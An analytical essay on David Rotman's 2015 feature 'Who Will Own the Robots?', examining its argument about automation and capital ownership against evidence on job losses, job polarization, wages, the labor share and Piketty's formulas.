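# David Rotman's "Who Will Own the Robots?" on automation, inequality and the ownership of capital

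## The article and its argument

*Who Will Own the Robots?* is a magazine feature by the journalist David Rotman about automation and the distribution of wealth. MIT Technology Review published it online on June 16, 2015, and in print in its July/August issue. Rotman asks who would receive the income if machines and software did much of the work people now do for a living. He answers in the closing paragraph that the owners of the machines would, and that most people could share in the gains if more of them became owners.

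The feature completes a series of three in MIT Technology Review. Rotman was the magazine's editor when the series began, according to a press release for the issue with the first article (MIT Technology Review, 2013), and he has the same title in the editor's letter that introduced the second. In *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (June 2013), he set the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's argument that digital technology was behind weak job growth against the doubts of several labor economists. *Technology and Inequality* (Rotman, 2014) is about the gap between the very rich and everyone else, and opens with the homeless people on public benches in downtown Palo Alto. The 2015 feature moves on to remedies. The short summary under its headline ends with the question of how people can get better at "sharing the wealth that technology creates".

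Automation here means using machines or software to do tasks that employers used to pay people to do. Most jobs bundle several tasks, so a machine can shrink or change a job without abolishing it. Individual machines are also taking on more tasks. *Robots and the Future of Jobs* (2015), a blogger's repost of the start of Rotman's feature, adds a photograph from Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, where one robot might weld, rivet, bond and install a component. Robots in car plants typically perform a single function.

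Capital means the machines, software, buildings and other assets that firms use in production, and the financial claims on those assets, such as shares. Workers receive wages and benefits, while owners of capital receive profits, dividends, interest and rent. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest.

A hypothetical example shows why the source of income matters. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour earns $40,000. If she cuts her hours to 1,500, her pay falls to $30,000. If she also owns assets that pay her $15,000 a year, she can make the same cut and still have $45,000, which is more money and more free time than she had on full-time wages alone. If a machine takes over her work entirely, she loses her wage but keeps the $15,000. In IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*, the labor economist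 Richard Freeman expresses the broader hope that workers can earn more from capital than from working if they own part of the robots that replace them.

### From Lipson's laboratory to the closing call

Rotman opens with Hod Lipson, an engineer who ran the Creative Machines Lab at Cornell University and was about to move it to Columbia. Lipson's projects included robots that "evolve" and robots that assemble themselves out of basic building blocks, and his Cornell colleagues were building robots to serve as baristas and kitchen help. A few years earlier, Lipson had demonstrated an algorithm that explained experimental data by formulating new scientific laws, which agreed with laws already known to be true. Rotman writes that Lipson "had automated scientific discovery". The example is well chosen because it shows automation extending beyond car plants to work that most readers would have thought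 safe from it.

Lipson told Rotman he had begun to worry that automation might provoke social upheaval by wiping out many people's livelihoods while making others very rich, a concern he could not have imagined a few years before. He pointed to deep learning and 3-D printing. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had in his view set off a revolution in artificial intelligence within two years, and 3-D printing was starting to change industrial production. For a long time, he said, people had understood that technology destroyed jobs but also created new and better ones. He now thought it was still creating better jobs "but also fewer ones".

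Lipson grants that the new jobs are good but objects that there are too few of them to replace those lost. An economy that loses 100 jobs and gains 80 better ones has improved the average job but left 20 people without one. He speaks of "the evidence" for this but gives Rotman no figures, and as an engineer he is better qualified to judge what machines can do than the total number of jobs in a country. PBS's *Should we fear the end of work* quotes him going much further, saying he has "no doubt" that all jobs, including creative ones, will be gone within 100 years.

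Rotman writes that it is "notoriously hard" to determine what goes into job creation and earnings, and particularly difficult to isolate the effect of technology from those of globalization, economic growth, access to education and tax policies. In the same decade, a country's firms may buy robots, its imports may rise and its government may change its taxes, but the national employment figure reflects only their combined effect. To separate the causes, an economist has to find industries or regions that were strongly affected by one and barely affected by the others. Rotman calls advances in technology only a "plausible, albeit partial, explanation" for the decline of the middle class, and the standfirst is similarly cautious, suggesting that technology "may be one culprit" in a jobs crisis.

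Rotman had been just as careful in 2013. He wrote in his article that it was hard to ignore Brynjolfsson and McAfee's "warning" that technology was widening the income gap. MIT Technology Review's publicists were less careful. When they quoted the sentence in the press release, they replaced the words "their warning" with an ellipsis, which presented the claim as Rotman's own conclusion.

Rotman then turns to Martin Ford, a much less cautious writer who had just published *Rise of the Robots: Technology and the Threat of a Jobless Future*. By Rotman's account, Ford points to driverless cars, 3-D printing and other new technologies that he thinks will eventually replace most workers. Rotman uses the book to ask how people would adapt to such a future, which leads him to discuss a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Ford feared mass unemployment and economic collapse if people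 handled robotics badly. When Worrall (2015) interviewed him for National Geographic that June and brought up Stephen Hawking's remark that artificial intelligence could end the human race, Ford called the idea science fiction.

The fears of people who built such systems had shifted in the same way. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had cofounded Narrative Science, a company whose software turns data into written stories. "We used to worry that robots would kill us," he said at a panel in October 2014, according to Northwestern University's *Hammond & Birnbaum Contribute as Moderators to McCormick Panel Discussion on Technology*. "Now we worry that robots will take our jobs." Hammond and his colleague Larry Birnbaum added that skepticism and fear had always accompanied technology, which is a reason to distrust the alarm but does not refute it.

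### The closing paragraph, step by step

Rotman explains his title only at the very end, in a paragraph that carries the whole argument about ownership. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. Robots and AI will replace many jobs.
2. Whoever owns the capital benefits when they do.
3. In recent decades the rewards of new technologies have gone largely to the richest.
4. Ownership of the machines can spread to more people.
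5. So most people could use the machines to raise their productivity, and gain both earnings and leisure.

Rotman writes that "dystopian visions" could become reality if the rewards keep going to the richest, but that a wealthier society could restore "the middle-class dream" if ownership spreads.

Rotman closes by writing that robots and AI will "inevitably" replace many jobs. The earlier pages do not prepare readers for this certainty, because they present technology as only one partial explanation among several for the decline of the middle class. The shift is partly defensible, since he could be unsure how much of that decline technology has caused and still be confident about its future effects. But that confidence needs its own support, and Rotman offers only Lipson's judgment and Ford's forecasts, neither of which is a measurement.

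The phrase "replace many jobs" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that machines will take over many jobs that exist today. History makes that close to certain, but it gives little cause for alarm, because just as many new jobs could appear elsewhere, and workers who move into equally good jobs do not need to own a robot to get by. The alarm depends on a stronger claim, either Lipson's, that fewer jobs will appear than vanish, or the claim that the new ones will pay worse. So "inevitably" fits the weaker reading, which gives Rotman's argument the least support. He could have dropped the word without weakening his argument, since wider ownership might be worth having even if machines replace only some jobs and nobody can say how many.

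Rotman asserts without argument that owners benefit from the machines they own, which is close to true by definition, at least when the machines turn a profit. He needs the less obvious claim that owners will take most of the gain and workers little of it. A machine can also raise its operator's pay or lower the price of what everyone buys. The labor share would show which way the gains have gone, but Rotman gives no figure for it in the closing paragraph. He also does not mention Thomas Piketty, the French economist whose *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* had made the concentration of wealth a popular subject the year before. He had discussed Piketty in the 2014 article, in a passage preserved in P2P Foundation's *How Technology Drives Inequality*. There he contrasts Piketty with Brynjolfsson, who thought technology was the biggest factor in the recent growth of inequality.

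Rotman's closing paragraph supports the claim that the richest have lately taken the rewards with a passing reference to the trend of recent decades, and here too he relies on the earlier articles. According to the MIT Technology Review editor's letter that introduced the 2014 piece, wages for Americans on low and middle incomes had been flat or falling since the 1970s, and the richest 1 percent held 34 percent of the country's wealth. These figures show that the rich pulled ahead but not that technology was the cause, and the editor writes that no one knows why inequality had grown so severe. The figures also don't show whether the people at the top grew rich as owners or as very highly paid employees, and only the former would support Rotman's emphasis on capital.

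Rotman raises the possibility of spreading ownership as an "if" and doesn't explain how it might come about. A University of British Columbia blogger who recommended the series in *Who will own the robots?* quoted the 2014 Global Wealth Report, which found that a person needed $3,650 in wealth to be in the richer half of the world's population and $77,000 to be in the top tenth. At an assumed return of 5 percent a year, $3,650 brings in about $180 and $77,000 brings in $3,850. The worker in the example above would need $300,000 to draw her $15,000. The bottom half of the world's people together owned less than 1 percent of its wealth, so few of them could use savings to buy their way into Rotman's happier future.

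His conclusion also conflates two ways in which ownership could help. He calls the machines "tools" that people could use to boost their productivity, which suggests a carpenter or a shopkeeper who owns a robot and earns more because their work yields more. A shareholder in a robot-making firm, by contrast, receives a dividend whether or not she works. The distinction matters because of the premise about lost jobs. If machines do replace many workers outright, those workers will need the dividend, since they will no longer have work that a tool could make more productive. Rotman's promise of more earnings together with more leisure best fits the shareholder, even though his language of tools and productivity describes the carpenter.

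### How readers took it

Bloggers who passed the feature on in the summer of 2015 mostly treated it as a subject for discussion. The *Who will own the robots?* post at British Columbia drew a moral question from the series, citing the economist Robert Solow's remark that any decent person should find it immoral for extreme poverty and extreme wealth to exist in the same society. Another blogger quoted the closing paragraph in full in an August entry that borrowed Rotman's title, and found it "cute enough" but complained that Rotman never mentions climate change. This blogger thought that in a world busy with disasters, a robot would be mainly survival equipment, and ownership would matter for that reason. The complaint has some basis, since Ford himself told Worrall that robots might make it even harder to halt climate change.

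The sharpest reaction came from a commenter on an online forum, who complained that articles of this kind were all alike. The commenter noted that Rotman himself admitted the causes are hard to separate, and accused him of carrying on regardless, "somewhere between Huxley and Orwell". The commenter argued that the jobs that had suffered since the postwar boom were those employers could send abroad, automate or postpone, which made automation one cause among three. The commenter also doubted that driverless vehicles would save much labor, because the armed forces' remotely piloted aircraft use three to four times the resources of conventional ones per flight hour. The commenter gave no source for that comparison, and military aircraft are a poor guide to taxis. The point about jobs sent abroad is harder to answer, because Rotman had already conceded it by listing globalization among the rival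 causes, and employment figures show the same loss whether a job moved overseas or was taken over by a machine.

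## Lost jobs, shrinking middle-wage work and stagnant pay

People who worry about automation often treat three claims as one: that the total number of jobs falls, that middle-paid jobs become scarcer, and that pay lags behind productivity, the value of what workers produce in an hour. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one can be true while the others are false.

Job losses, a shrinking middle and stagnant pay can each occur without the other two. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 30 earn $60,000 a year, 40 earn $40,000 and 30 earn $20,000. If software takes over 20 of the middle-paid jobs, and half of the people who held them move to the best-paid work and half to the worst-paid, the middle shrinks by half. All 100 people still work, average pay is still $40,000, and if productivity has not changed, pay has not fallen behind it. If machines instead eliminate one job in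 ten at every level, and the pay of the remaining 90 workers rises in step with productivity, the middle is still the same share of the workforce. If all 100 workers keep their old jobs while output per hour rises by 20 percent and pay by 3 percent, pay falls well behind productivity with no loss of jobs.

### Productivity and employment after 2000

The case for a fall in total jobs relies heavily on one chart of productivity and total employment in the United States. In his 2013 article for MIT Technology Review, Rotman writes that Brynjolfsson considers it the most damning evidence. Productivity and employment rose together for decades after the Second World War, but from 2000 productivity kept climbing while employment sagged. Brynjolfsson and McAfee called this the "great decoupling" and held technology responsible for both trends. By the time Bernstein and Raman (2015) interviewed them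 for Harvard Business Review in *The Great Decoupling*, they had added output per person, which had kept growing, and median household income, which was lower after inflation than in 1998.

The chart is weaker evidence than it looks. Employment equals total output divided by output per worker, so it grows only when output grows faster than productivity. If productivity rises by 2 percent, firms need about 1 percent more workers when output rises by 3 percent, and no more when output rises by 2 percent. Lawrence Mishel makes this point in the Economic Policy Institute's *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming*, and blames slow job growth on the collapse of two asset bubbles and a weak policy response. The gap on the chart is consistent with both his explanation and Brynjolfsson's. No economic law keeps the two lines together, since productivity can rise indefinitely but employment can't outgrow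 the adult population for long.

A reply to Rotman's article on the blog Conversable Economist adds that 2000 was a poor starting point because the dot-com bubble had inflated employment. Job growth was also bound to slow after the baby boomers and large numbers of women had entered the workforce in earlier decades. The labor economists Rotman interviewed were doubtful too. Freeman did not think technology could change enough industries quickly enough to explain the recent numbers. David Autor of MIT agreed that something had changed in 2000 but saw little evidence linking it to computers. Lawrence Katz of Harvard knew of no period in history when technology had reduced the number of jobs for long, though he said it was "genuinely a question" whether the pattern would hold.

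Brynjolfsson and McAfee faced a more difficult objection at a forum in Washington on February 19, 2015. According to The Hamilton Project's *The future of work in the age of the machine* (2015), both men gave opening talks, and Brynjolfsson then joined a panel on the future of jobs with Autor and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015) quotes the exchange at length and sides with Summers. He argued that if machines were transforming work, whether by helping workers or replacing them, productivity should be surging, but its growth over the previous dozen years had been "dismal". He added that a shop would have to hire people to install its new checkout systems before it could dismiss the cashiers, so automation should increase employment at first. Summers believed there were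 too few jobs, but he wanted more demand in the economy and thought calls for better training evaded the problem.

Brynjolfsson conceded to Bernstein and Raman that productivity growth had fallen back to its pre-1996 rate by the mid-2000s. He gave two main reasons for thinking that the figures understated the change. National accounts leave out free goods such as Wikipedia, and new technologies take time to raise productivity. American productivity grew slowly from 1906 to 1928, while firms were first adopting electricity and the internal combustion engine, and soared later. A delay is plausible, but it supports a forecast about technology's later effects. Summers had already pointed out that anyone who expects those effects to arrive later can't also blame technology for large job losses today.

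Economists continued to discuss the puzzle after the forum. In December 2015, Bruegel's *The puzzle of technical dis-employment and productivity slowdown* quoted Summers, who listed airports with fewer ticket takers and shops without cashiers but still found it hard to reconcile these changes with slow productivity growth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later addressed the same paradox, that new technologies are visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

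### Whose pay, and at what prices

Stagnant pay is easier to document than a shortage of jobs. Kearney, Hershbein and Boddy (2015), in *The Future of Work in the Age of the Machine*, report that the median American male worker's wage rose by only 3 percent between 1979 and 2014, while productivity grew substantially. The apparent size of the gap depends on several choices about how to compare pay and productivity.

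The gap between productivity and pay depends partly on whether pay is measured by the median or the mean. If five workers earn $20, $25, $30, $45 and $80 an hour, the median is $30 and the mean is $40. If the best-paid worker's wage rises to $130, the mean rises to $50 but the median stays at $30. Productivity is an average, so the median wage can fall behind it just because the best-paid workers' wages grow faster than everyone else's. The gap also depends on whether pay means wages alone or total compensation, which includes benefits such as employers' payments for health insurance. When an employer puts a raise into insurance, compensation goes up but the wage doesn't.

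The choice of price index also affects comparisons of pay and productivity. Economists usually adjust wages for consumer prices, but adjust output for the prices of what the economy produces. Suppose that revenue per hour and hourly pay both rise by 50 percent in dollars, while output prices rise by 20 percent and consumer prices by 30 percent. Measured productivity then rises by 25 percent and real pay by about 15 percent, even though workers receive the same share of revenue as before.

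Rotman's argument is about the owners of machines, and only a gap between productivity and average compensation, measured in the same prices, shows that income has moved to them from workers. The 3 percent figure is bad news for the men it describes, but it can't show that the income they missed went to those owners.

### How computers thin out the middle

Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, explains why middle-paid work has shrunk. A conventional computer program follows instructions, so a programmer has to understand every step of a task before a machine can do it. Autor calls tasks that follow explicit rules "routine". They include bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly, and they make up much of the work in many middle-paid jobs. As computing became vastly cheaper, especially after 1980, firms bought computers to do these tasks instead of paying clerks and machine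 operators.

Professionals and managers spend more of their time on what Autor calls abstract tasks, such as solving problems, persuading people and judging unfamiliar cases. Easy access to information makes them more productive. Their pay tends to rise because demand for their services has kept up and newcomers need years of training before they can compete. Cleaners, waiters and home health aides do manual tasks that require them to see, move and adapt to their surroundings. Computers neither replace these workers nor help them much. Employment in such jobs can grow as the rest of society gets richer and buys more services, but wages are held down because almost anyone can enter them, including people who have lost office and factory jobs.

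Employment therefore grows at the top and the bottom while the middle shrinks, a pattern economists call job polarization. In the United States, sales, office, production and operative jobs made up 60 percent of employment in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Autor also cites figures for 16 European countries, showing that the share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell in all of them between 1993 and 2010. The declines ranged from about 5 percentage points in Portugal to 15 in Ireland. Such a similar shift in so many countries suggests a common cause, and computers are a good candidate. Trade is another, and Autor also lists weaker unions, minimum wages and tax policy. He writes that it would be foolish to attribute the changes to any single cause.

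As Autor told Rotman in 2013, all of this can happen without the total number of jobs falling. In his 2015 essay, Autor complains that journalists and even experts "tend to overstate the extent of machine substitution for human labor". They see the task that a machine takes over but overlook the tasks that automation makes more valuable. He compares production to a chain. Strengthening one link does little good while most of the others are likely to break, but once machines have made the others reliable, the remaining human link matters a great deal.

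### Tellers after the cash machine

Automation did not eliminate bank tellers, even though cash machines took over the most visible part of their work. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Yet Autor, citing evidence from the economist James Bessen, reports that the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) explains that the machines made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but banks opened 43 percent more urban branches to compete for customers. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

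Bessen's figures for urban branches imply that teller jobs fell slightly, from 2,000 (twenty tellers in each of 100 branches) to 1,859 (thirteen in each of 143). New branches made up for most of the loss but not all of it. Autor notes that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so cash machines were not the only cause of the expansion, and that tellers declined as a share of American employment. The case shows that a machine can do most of a job without destroying most of the jobs. But it doesn't establish what will happen in other cases, because the outcome depended on customers wanting more branches and on branches still needing people.

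Bessen's other example, weaving, shows how much demand can matter. Power looms eliminated 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weavers grew. Output had to grow more than fiftyfold for that to happen, and it did because cloth had been expensive and people had little of it. By contrast, the share of American workers employed on farms fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, because people who can afford more food soon stop wanting it and spend the money on something else.

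Even when total employment holds up, the gains may go to different people. Autor says a teller who can count money but can't build relationships with customers will do badly in a modern bank. Henry Siu, an economist at the University of British Columbia who studies the decline of routine jobs, says in UBC News' *Rise of the robots* (2017), "Of course [robots] take our jobs". He adds that robots also create jobs, but that people who lose their jobs need the flexibility and skills to adapt.

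### Do shrinking occupations explain low wages?

Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, accept much of this history but deny that it explains wages. In *Don't Blame the Robots*, Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) point out that middle-wage occupations have been losing ground since at least 1950, whereas wage inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s. The steady decline of these occupations is therefore a poor explanation for the later rise in inequality. Wages in low-paid service jobs didn't follow employment either. Nearly all their wage growth came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and their wages fell in the 2000s as that share grew. The economists also find that much of the growth in inequality took place within occupations, among accountants, for example, which the movement of jobs between occupations can't explain.

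Autor calls the critique "for the most part extremely careful" but rejects its claim that low-wage service employment only started growing in the 2000s, which he says conflicts with all the comparable research he knows. He considers polarization beyond doubt and its effect on wages the real issue. On that issue, he concedes that his own data show no relative growth in the best-paid fifth of occupations between 1999 and 2007, and that wages at the bottom fell while employment there expanded. He has a "strong hunch" that displaced middle-skilled workers crowded into manual jobs.

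Mishel had answered an earlier version of this argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*. He objected that crowding does not readily explain why low-paid workers' wages kept pace with the middle in the 1980s, did much better in the 1990s and did much worse in the 2000s. He also overstated Autor's agreement with him, crediting Autor with the finding that occupational trends "do not drive wage patterns or wage inequality", words that appear in Mishel's own 2013 paper. Autor's position in 2015 was milder: he would not generally expect polarized employment to produce polarized wages.

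Mishel has the stronger case on wages, and Autor on occupations. EconoFact's *The Shrinking Share of Middle-Income Jobs* (2022) supports both. Among American workers without a college degree, the share in middle-paid occupations fell from 43 percent in 1980 to 29 percent in 2016, mostly because of a shift into low-paid work. But moves between occupations explain only part of the change in these workers' wages. Many European countries also lost middle-paid jobs but did not have the same rise in inequality, because collective bargaining or regulation gave people in low-paid service work better wages and benefits. Technology may strongly affect which jobs shrink but have less effect on what the remaining jobs pay.

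### Counting industrial robots

Much of this dispute is about computers and occupations, but Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*, counted robots in 14 industries (mostly in manufacturing) across 17 developed countries. Between 1993 and 2007, the price of industrial robots, adjusted for quality, fell by about 80 percent, and the number of robots per hour worked rose by about 150 percent.

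A simple comparison of industries could mislead, because industries that are already thriving might buy more robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore used American data from 1980, before robots were common, to calculate the fraction of each industry's working hours in occupations whose tasks robots would eventually be able to do. Industries with a high fraction went on to adopt robots faster, but their productivity had not grown unusually fast beforehand, which makes it more likely that the robots caused the later gains.

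On these estimates, robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, a sixth of the total. They raised wages and had no significant effect on total hours worked or on the labor share. Low-skilled workers lost hours, as did middle-skilled workers to a lesser extent, but high-skilled workers did not. Autor describes a different pattern for computers, which do not displace low-skilled manual workers. The published version, *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), repeats the productivity estimate and adds that robots lowered output prices, so some of the gain reached customers.

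In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compare US commuting zones, local areas within which people live and work, and reach a gloomier conclusion. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduces the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In a population of 100,000 people of whom 60,000 work, that means 60 extra robots and 200 fewer people with jobs, or about three jobs per robot. Before 1990, the areas that would become most exposed to robots had followed similar trends to other areas, which is evidence against the idea that they were declining anyway. MIT Sloan puts the national loss at about 400,000 jobs, which is serious for the towns concerned but small in a country with more than 130 million jobs.

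The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. When a factory lays people off, nearby shops and restaurants lose customers. A comparison of local areas captures that damage, but a comparison of industries may miss it. The countries studied also differ. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, pooled 644 estimates from 33 studies of employment and found a minimal overall effect, with worse results in the United States and in manufacturing. *Robots and wages*, a meta-analysis of 55 papers, finds an average wage effect close to zero. It also finds signs that researchers who study the United States have selectively reported negative results, so the American figures may overstate the harm.

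Schneider (2024), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, raises a similar problem for the optimists. He collected more than 1,800 estimates from 81 studies and found strong evidence of publication bias in favor of positive results. After correcting for it, he concludes that robots have raised productivity only marginally at best. If so, Graetz and Michaels's estimate is probably too high, and robots have created less new wealth for anyone to own than it implies.

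### When the tasks are no longer routine

These studies measure the effects of machines that weld, cut and assemble, so they offer little evidence about the kind of software that worried Lipson. Autor's reassurance about skilled work is also less convincing now. It depended on what he calls Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. People know how to do many things that they can't explain, so they can't write programs to do them. His examples include identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis. In 2026, AI systems do all three. Autor recognized that machine learning might make this possible by letting computers infer from examples what no programmer can spell out, but he judged the remaining obstacles "immense".

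Professionals may still gain from such systems, for the same reasons that bank tellers kept their jobs after the cash machine arrived. A lawyer whose software drafts contracts can take on more clients, if there are more and they still want a lawyer. But Autor's prediction that computers will help people at the top and displace people in the middle no longer follows from the difference between routine and abstract tasks. Settling the matter requires comparing office occupations that use the new software heavily with similar ones that don't, rather than relying on estimates from car plants. Even a clear fall in jobs in the exposed occupations wouldn't prove Lipson's claim about the total, because people those employers turn away may find work elsewhere, perhaps at lower pay.

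## How income divides between workers and owners

The owners of machines may collect a growing part of what the economy produces even if every worker displaced by a machine finds another job at the same wage. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is therefore directly relevant to Rotman's premise that owners benefit. Determining whether the gains went to the richest also requires figures on who owns capital.

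Suppose firms automate and an economy's output rises from 100 to 110. If the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 60.5, while owners' income rises from 40 to 49.5. Owners get 9.5 of the 10 units of new output, and workers as a group get the other 0.5. If the labor share falls to 50 percent instead, workers' total pay drops to 55. Their total pay stays at 60 if the labor share falls to about 54.5 percent (60 divided by 110).

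If the richest tenth of people own 80 percent of the capital, they receive 7.6 of the extra 9.5, and everyone else shares 1.9. The 80 percent is an assumption, but a reasonable one for the United States. In 2024 the wealthiest tenth held about two-thirds of all household wealth, which includes homes, and nearly nine-tenths of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, a fall in the labor share would not put the rich further ahead. Inequality can also grow without any change in the labor share, as when a company cuts its clerks' pay by $1 million and gives the money to its chief executive, because both sums are wages.

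### A record low

American workers' share of output was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). It was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and still 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). At the 2000 share, workers would earn about 21 percent more from the same output.

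A second official measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was lower still, at 49.6 percent in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two figures measure different things. The 52.8 percent covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of self-employed people's earnings from their labor. The 49.6 percent is employees' compensation alone as a share of all income in the country, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

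Inflation partly explains why the labor share reached its record low when it did. The labor share equals hourly pay divided by the dollar value of an hour's output, so it falls whenever productivity and prices together rise faster than pay. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 2.6 percent and productivity at 1.4 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), so the share could fall only because firms' prices rose by more than the difference. After inflation, hourly compensation fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent, which implies that consumer prices were rising at about 6 percent. A burst of inflation can't explain a decline that began around 2000, but it is a reason not to attribute the latest drop to machines.

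### When cheaper machines enrich their owners

Cheaper machines can raise or lower capital's share of income, because firms buy more machines but pay less for each one. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labor with capital when their relative price changes. With an elasticity of 1, a 10 percent fall in the price of capital relative to labor leads firms to use about 10 percent more capital per worker, which leaves capital's share roughly unchanged.

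Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income and owners receive $40, and the cost of using a machine then falls by half relative to wages. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 1, firms double the number of machines per worker and the capital share stays at 40 percent. If it is 1.5, they use 2.8 times as many machines per worker and the capital share rises to about 49 percent. If it is 0.5, they use 1.4 times as many and the capital share falls to 32 percent, so most of the benefit of cheaper machines goes to workers.

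Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below 1. The best-known exception comes from *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), in which Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman compared countries where the price of investment goods had fallen at different speeds. They estimated an elasticity of about 1.25 and attributed roughly half of the worldwide decline in the labor share to cheaper equipment. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), Gechert, Havranek and colleagues pooled the published estimates and found an average of 0.9, which dropped to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and weaknesses in method. If the corrected figure is even roughly right, cheaper equipment should have raised the labor share.

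Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose study of robots and local employment appears above, offer a way around this problem. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they argue that automation lets machines do tasks that only people could do before, as well as making existing machines cheaper. Suppose that production consists of ten tasks, that each absorbs a tenth of all spending, and that people do six of them. When a machine takes over one of the six, the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent, even though the ten tasks are no easier to substitute for one another than before. New tasks that only people can do push the share back up. This account fits Rotman's argument better than the one about prices, but it implies that the labor share falls only if automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, and no rule determines whether it will. Graetz and Michaels found that industrial robots had no significant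 effect on the labor share.

### What Piketty's formulas add

Piketty writes the capital share as *r* × β, where *r* is the average annual return on capital and β is the value of all capital divided by a year's national income. In his 2014 article, Rotman reports that private wealth in some European countries had climbed to 500 or 600 percent of national income, close to the level of the early 1900s. At a return of 5 percent, the owners of capital receive 30 percent of national income if their capital is worth six years' income, and 20 percent if it is worth four.

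The formula is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict the capital share without an assumption about how the return changes as capital accumulates. If capital grows from four years' income to six and the return falls from 5 percent to 3.3 percent, the capital share stays at about 20 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, the return falls further and the capital share falls too. Piketty's prediction of a rising capital share requires an elasticity above 1, but most estimates are not that high.

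Robots could help capital keep or raise its share of income, the economist Brad DeLong argued in Equitable Growth's *Reviewing Lawrence H. Summers's Review of Piketty III* (2014). Steam engines replaced strong backs and assembly lines replaced nimble fingers, he wrote, but every machine still needed a human brain to control it. Adding machines therefore raised the demand for brains and lowered the return on each machine. Computers that control machines weaken this check on the capital share. DeLong thought that people would be left with creative insight and work that requires personal contact, and wondered whether capital and labor would still be complements in such an economy. He thought Piketty's own main argument was instead a political one, that the wealthy get governments to protect their returns.

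Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel took up the same idea in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), arguing that Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right about the future if AI and robots can fully replace workers. The low estimates of the elasticity neither support nor refute this argument, because they come from economies in which machines could not do most jobs.

Piketty's more famous inequality, *r* > *g*, in which *r* is the return on capital and *g* is the economy's growth rate, is about how fortunes last. Someone with $10 million and a 5 percent return receives $500,000 a year. If the economy grows by 1.5 percent, she has to reinvest only $150,000 for her fortune to keep pace with average incomes, and she can spend the other $350,000. If she reinvests more, her fortune grows faster than average incomes. Rotman writes that when *r* exceeds *g*, the money of the rich "piles up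 while wages rise more slowly if at all", but that follows only if the rich save enough. If they spend the difference, the return can exceed the growth rate forever without any change in the labor share.

Rotman also writes that economic growth (*g*) was higher than the return on capital (*r*) for most of the 20th century and still is. In Piketty's data, this is true only of the return that owners kept after taxes and wartime losses. The return before tax was higher than growth throughout. Growth therefore exceeded what owners kept because of war and taxation, neither of which has much to do with technology.

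### Supermanagers, superstars and owners

Much of the rise in American inequality took place within labor's share of income. Piketty told Rotman that skills alone could not explain incomes at the very top, and he blamed the way companies set executive pay. By his calculation, about 70 percent of the top 0.1 percent of earners are corporate executives, whom he calls "supermanagers". Most of their income counts as wages. If Piketty is right, their high pay comes largely from weak boards of directors and has little to do with automation.

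Brynjolfsson attributes the same incomes to technology. He borrows the superstar idea from a 1981 paper by the economist Sherwin Rosen, who argued that film, radio and television had let the best performers reach a huge audience and take most of the money. Software has the same effect in business. A local tax adviser can serve a few hundred clients, but the company with the best tax program can serve everyone at almost no extra cost, so few people will pay for the second best. In *New World Order* (2014), Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Spence argued that people who asked whether technology favored labor or capital had overlooked its power to create new sources of both. They concluded that as labor and capital become more plentiful, the greatest rewards will go to people with good ideas, which remain scarce.

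Mishel objected in his Economic Policy Institute article that Brynjolfsson and McAfee need the superstar theory only because their main explanation, a rising demand for skill, can't account for the incomes of the top 1 percent. The objection is fair in that their case is untidy, but two different causes may well have been at work in different parts of the income scale. Piketty's supermanagers are harder to explain with the superstar theory, because executives at oil companies and supermarket chains don't sell copies of their work.

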